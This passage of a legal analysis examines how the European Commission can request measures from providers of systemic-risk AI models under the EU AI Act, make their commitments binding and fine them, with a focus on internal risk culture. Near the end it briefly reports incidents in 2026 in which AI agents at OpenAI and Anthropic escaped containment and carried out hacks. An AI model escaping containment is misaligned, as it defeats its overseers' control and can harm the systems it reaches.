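None of these regulators defined a healthy culture and then fined a company for falling short of it. APRA came closest, but it imposed a capital requirement rather than a fine. In the other cases, the regulator relied on a dated instruction, an inadequate document or a safeguard that did not work. Because the failure was specific, the regulator knew where to look and avoided a dispute about what culture means.

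AI providers differ from banks in ways that make even APRA's approach hard to copy. The table also includes very large platforms, which are more like AI providers than banks are.

| | Large euro-area banks | Very large platforms | Providers of models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need a licence to operate | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator checks whether senior managers are suitable | Yes | No | No |
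| Binding rules on internal governance | Article 74 of the Capital Requirements Directive | Article 41 of the DSA | None specific to governance; recital 114 mentions it |
| Outside audit required by law | Yes, of the accounts | Yes, of compliance with the DSA | No |
| EU-level enforcement since | 2014 | 2023 | 2026 |

A bank that loses its licence has to close, so it has good reason to fix a problem its supervisor criticises before the supervisor can prove a breach. AI providers don't need a licence to operate, and they have no capital requirements that the Commission could raise.

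Bank supervisors also know their companies better. The ECB has a permanent team of ECB staff and national supervisors for each large bank, and US examiners have long worked inside the country's largest banks. The Dutch central bank has employed psychologists for more than a decade to study how boards make decisions.

The ECB oversees more than 100 large banks and has seen some of them get into trouble, so it can compare a bank with others and recognise warning signs. The AI Office supervises far fewer companies with such models and has supervised none of them for long. If most of them handle internal objections badly, the Office may have no good example to point to.

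Platforms are the more realistic comparison, but the Commission had an advantage there too, because anyone could test Temu's marketplace by ordering a toy. The Commission still took 19 months to impose a fine after opening its investigation in October 2024. To learn how an AI company treated an engineer who objected to a release, the Commission would have to rely on the company's own records or on someone willing to talk.

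## Orders, binding commitments and fines

Once the Commission has evidence that a provider manages systemic risk badly, it can request changes, make commitments offered by the provider binding, or impose a fine. It can fine a provider for breaching any of the AI Act's duties for models, but its power to order changes is narrower, which leaves an important gap for risk culture.

### The measures the Commission can request

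Article 93 of the AI Act currently lets the European Commission request three kinds of measures from providers "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores a request risks a fine, so these requests work much like orders.

| Measure | Specific condition | Use against a poor risk culture |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | Very little, as these articles cover documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU |
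| Implement mitigation measures | An evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" | Possible, if better governance would reduce that risk |
| Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it | None | Legally open, but hard to justify |

The first row does not include Article 55, and the Digital Omnibus did not add it. The Commission therefore cannot simply order a provider to comply with its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, let alone to appoint an independent risk officer. Summaries of the Act often omit this limit. For example, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists "corrective or risk-mitigation measures" among the Commission's powers without mentioning conditions.

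The Commission could cite Recital 164 in support of a wider reading. According to the copy on Springlex, an online collection of EU law, the recital says compliance with providers' obligations should be enforceable through requests for "appropriate measures", and it does not exclude Article 55. But a recital cannot add Article 55 to the list in the Act's operative text. The separate condition for mitigation measures also suggests that legislators wanted the Commission to examine a model before telling its provider how to manage the risks.

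Oddly, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 but cannot directly order it to stop. The threat of a second fine for continuing the infringement may have a similar effect to an order.

Article 54 offers a limited way around the gap by requiring providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, whose tasks include verifying that the provider meets its Article 55 duties. The Commission could request that a provider give its representative the documents needed for this check. The representative would then also see how the provider is governed, but this would not change who decides whether to release a model.

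The second row is more promising. Suppose the Commission's evaluators find that a model can plan attacks on hospital networks, and it emerges that the provider's own testers had found this months earlier but a manager never passed on their report. The Commission could request both a technical safeguard and a rule that testers send such results directly to the chief risk officer. The Code's glossary counts governance as mitigation, which would help answer any objection that a reporting rule is not a mitigation measure, and the rule would address the risk that the evaluation had found. A request for a yearly staff survey would be harder to defend because its link to attacks on hospitals is remote.

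The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without evaluating it first, but EU law requires such a drastic step to be proportionate. A court would probably not accept that the Commission had to take a safe model off the market because its developer treats dissenters badly. This power matters for culture mainly as a threat, because a provider that fears a restriction over a dangerous capability has good reason to offer governance changes along with technical fixes.

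Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that providers have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's market surveillance regulation. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking it. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first but must hear the provider afterwards.

### How a vague promise could become a binding commitment

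Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers "commitments to implement mitigation measures" during this dialogue, the Commission may by decision make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

The power in Article 93(3) to make a provider's commitments binding is probably the most useful one in the Act for risk culture. The Commission can use it without evaluating the model or finding noncompliance, and a provider that volunteers a change in governance is unlikely to argue later that Article 55 doesn't cover governance. Lawfare compares the mechanism to commitments in EU competition law. In *Alrosa* (2010), the Court of Justice accepted that companies offering such commitments may concede more than the Commission could have imposed on them. The same reasoning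 would let the Commission accept changes under the AI Act that it has no power to order.

However, the Commission cannot force a provider to offer commitments, and any offer must address a systemic risk, so a general promise to treat staff with respect would not qualify. Lawfare warns that if dialogues produce only vague, non-binding assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. Making a vague assurance binding would be worse, because the Commission would close the matter in exchange for a commitment it could not check.

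Suppose a provider's Framework promises to "encourage open discussion of risk", and the AI Office learns that managers released a model with strong cyberattack capabilities without answering their testers' written objections. The provider could offer these commitments:

1. Before each release of a model with systemic risk in the EU, the provider will give everyone who tested it for cyberattack capabilities at least five working days to object in writing.
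2. The head of research will answer every objection in writing, with reasons, before the provider decides on the release.
3. The chief risk officer will send the objections and answers, without names, to the board's risk committee before the decision and to the AI Office within ten working days after it.
4. An outside lawyer will review any dismissal or demotion of a person who objected in the previous 12 months.
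5. The provider will give its staff the full text of these commitments.
6. For three years, a reviewer approved by the AI Office will check every six months whether the provider has kept them.

None of these commitments mentions culture, and the AI Office could check nearly all of them against dates and documents. The fifth is included because Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish commitments or consult anyone about them. In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary and invite comments before it accepts commitments. Testers are best placed to notice a breach, but they cannot report one if they don't know what their employer promised.

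Managers could still give every objection the same brief reply, and frightened staff could stop objecting. But the AI Office would see the replies, and if several frontier releases passed without any objections, it would have reason to ask why. As with Commonwealth Bank's remedial plan, the regulator would check actions that ought to improve the culture, because it cannot measure the culture itself.

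### What happens if a provider breaks a binding commitment

In competition law, the Commission can fine a company simply for breaking a binding commitment. In 2013, it fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to offer millions of Windows users the choice of web browsers the company had promised. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission a similar power.

The AI Act does not make clear whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking a binding commitment. It allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but the provider offers a commitment rather than the Commission requesting it. A provider could therefore argue that it cannot be fined for breaking one. The Commission could reply that its decision made the commitment an obligation under Article 93, but a court might hesitate to interpret a penalty provision that broadly.

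Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaches its binding commitments. It is safest to assume that a breach revives the original case. The AI Office may then need to prove the original infringement years later, so it should keep the evidence that led to the dialogue. It could also use formal requests for information to obtain regular written reports from the provider, since a false report would then be a clear ground for a fine.

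### The grounds for a fine

According to the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for information under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

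Only the first ground requires the Commission to show that the provider broke a substantive duty, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The others cover obstruction of supervision, which the Commission can prove mostly from its own correspondence.

The best guide to intent and negligence is *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023. Berlin's data protection authority had fined the property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The company argued that under German law the authority first had to attribute the infringement to an identified manager.

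The Court rejected this argument. It held that an authority can fine a company directly, whether or not its management knew of the infringement. But it also held that the company must have acted intentionally or negligently. This means that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised it was breaking the law.

The case concerned the GDPR, but Article 101 requires intent or negligence even more explicitly. If someone in a product team deleted testers' warnings from a risk assessment, the Commission would probably not have to name that person or show that the board knew. This matters at a company with a poor risk culture, where bad news often fails to reach the board.

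The fault requirement helps the provider when a duty is vague. A company that removes a bad test result can hardly be unaware that it is breaking its duty to assess risks, but one that relies on informal meetings instead of a staff survey may honestly and reasonably believe it is doing enough. That defence weakens once the AI Office has told the company that it is not.

### The highest possible fine

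The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 applies this maximum to all four grounds for a fine, so Lawfare is mistaken in giving a lower one, 1% or €7.5 million, for unanswered requests and refused access. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which sets them for supplying misleading information to national authorities and the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

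| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Actual ceiling | Ceiling under the mistaken figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | €200 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |

The percentage determines the ceiling once turnover exceeds €500 million. Below that, the ceiling is fixed at €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, it is 7.5%. Article 99 applies the lower of the two amounts to small companies, but Article 101 has no such rule, so even a start-up with no revenue could in theory be fined €15 million.

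It is less certain whose turnover counts when a larger group owns the provider. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court based the GDPR's ceiling on the turnover of the whole economic unit to which a company belongs, but it relied partly on a GDPR recital that refers to competition law. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions only the provider's turnover. Lawfare assumes that the parent company's turnover counts and puts the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

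In competition cases, the "preceding" year used to calculate the maximum fine is the year before the decision, not the year before the infringement. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a provider whose revenue triples during a two-year investigation will face a ceiling three times as high by the end.

A fine for a failure connected with risk culture would probably be well below these ceilings, at least at first. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive.

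### How commitments in the Code affect the amount

Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in the Code and under Article 93(3), but does not specify whether they raise or lower a fine. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, partly answers this by noting that adherence to the Code may be a mitigating factor. Since the mitigating factor is adherence, signing the Code should not be enough to earn a reduction.

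A competition case shows how such a promise can reduce one fine and increase a later one. In 1988, the Commission reduced a fine on British Sugar partly because the company had introduced a programme to prevent further infringements. Ten years later, it fined British Sugar for taking part in price-fixing and treated the company's disregard for its own programme as an aggravating factor. The Commission has since said that it treats the mere existence of a compliance programme as neither aggravating nor mitigating, but Article 101 of the AI Act requires it to take commitments in the Code into account.

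The most likely consequence of breaking the culture measure is a smaller reduction in any fine. Suppose the Commission considers a fine of €100 million appropriate and would normally take off 20% for a provider that follows the Code. A signatory that had kept its promises on testing and cybersecurity but done nothing about culture might get 15% off and pay €85 million instead of €80 million. If the infringement had nothing to do with culture, such as poor security for model weights, the Commission would have little reason to make the reduction smaller.

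A signatory that breaks a promise could face a higher fine when the Commission assesses fault. If the provider's Framework says that the head of research answers all written objections, and that person ignored them before a dangerous release, the provider will struggle to present the failure as an innocent mistake. Whether the provider acted deliberately or carelessly also affects how serious the infringement is.

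Binding commitments are likely to affect a fine more, whether the provider kept or broke them. A provider that kept them can show that it fixed a problem under supervision. One that broke them knew exactly what it had to do and had persuaded the Commission to drop a case in return for the commitments, which is probably the strongest argument for raising a fine.

### The procedure for imposing a fine

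The European Commission's implementing regulation sets out how a case proceeds from opening to decision. The Commission chooses whether and when to open formal proceedings. Because it can request information and evaluate models beforehand, opening proceedings mainly shows that it is considering a fine. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case.

The Commission can impose interim measures before opening proceedings, but a provider might challenge their legal basis. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, and the power to keep a model off the market arguably goes beyond that. The challenge might fail, because the Court of Justice accepted in *Camera Care* (1980) that the Commission had an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases.

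If the Commission intends to impose a fine, it sends the provider preliminary findings. Only then does the provider gain access to the Commission's file, in two forms:

- The provider itself receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted.
- A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file without redactions. They may not share it with the provider.

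The Commission's internal documents and those of the AI Board and the Scientific Panel stay closed to both groups.

These rules create a risk for whistleblowers. Under Article 9 of the regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents agree that the Commission may grant access to those documents. The Commission can redact a name, but if only three people received a memo, the provider may still identify the source. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would seriously harm the person who supplied it.

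The Commission has exposed a whistleblower before. In 1973, Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told it about the company's illegal pricing practices. During its investigation, the Commission gave Roche copies of documents that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985, the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate him for half of the damage he suffered. The AI Office can reduce the risk of exposing a source by using a leaked memo only as a lead, requesting a broad set of documents that includes it, and citing the provider's own copy in the findings.

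The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore late submissions. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, although companies in competition cases can ask for one. A hearing would be useful in a dispute about culture, which can depend heavily on whether a manager's account of a meeting is credible.

If the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can challenge it before the EU's General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The five-year limitation period for imposing fines stops running while a case is pending. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine, and this period can restart.

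Article 101 gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. An appeal may therefore be worthwhile even for a provider that has a weak case against the finding of infringement, if it has a strong case that the fine is too high. The courts would also decide for themselves whether Article 55 covers risk culture, and their answer would bind the Commission in later cases against other providers.

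### Conduct before August 2026

The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the fines in Article 101 did not apply until a year later. A provider that broke the law in that first year has a stronger argument against a fine than the Commission has for one. Under Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, nobody may receive a heavier penalty than the one that applied when they committed the offence, and no fine applied that year. The EU courts apply this principle to competition fines as well. The Commission could argue that the provider knew a penalty was coming, since the text had been public since 2024.

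Signatories have a further defence. In its general questions and answers, the European Commission promised that the AI Office would not consider signatories to have broken the Code during the first year if they did not implement every commitment immediately. A signatory that had no reporting channel in spring 2026 can rely on this promise. It covers slow implementation, so it would hardly protect a company that had deceived the AI Office.

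The Commission can fine conduct that began before 2 August 2026 if it continued after that date. If a provider wrote an inadequate risk assessment in March 2026 and kept the model on the market without correcting the assessment, the infringement continued into the period when fines applied. The Commission should count the infringement's duration only from August, but it can use older documents as evidence, such as an email from May 2026 showing that managers knew about the problem.

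The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened before the Commission could impose fines. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 31 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its own (Fortune, 2026). The Commission was already in talks with both companies that day, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It would have a stronger case over what the companies did from August onwards, including whether they updated their risk assessments, reported everything they had to and answered its questions truthfully.

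### Older models

*Article 111*, a commentary on the amended Act, confirms that the Digital Omnibus kept the deadline of 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. Until then, the Commission cannot fine a provider for failing to meet its Article 55 duties for such a model.

Providers may disagree with the AI Office about which models count as old. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model. A provider could therefore argue that a version it released in 2026 is still the model it placed on the market in early 2025. This argument fails for models built on a new pre-training run, which leading developers start regularly.

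Evidence about an old model can still be useful. If managers ignored warnings about a 2024 model and later ignored similar ones about a 2026 model, the earlier messages help show that the second failure was not accidental, even though only that failure can lead to a fine.

### Cases by December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, there were no known formal proceedings or fines under Article 101. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the investigating consisted of requests for information. The formal investigations that Stanciuc described as in preparation had not yet opened.

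There were also no publicly known requests for measures or binding commitments under Article 93. If the Commission opens proceedings against the two companies, it will first have to address the exemption for testing and the date of the incidents. Both companies have models with systemic risk on the EU market, so they could try to avoid that dispute by offering commitments on how they contain their agents and handle warnings from staff during tests.
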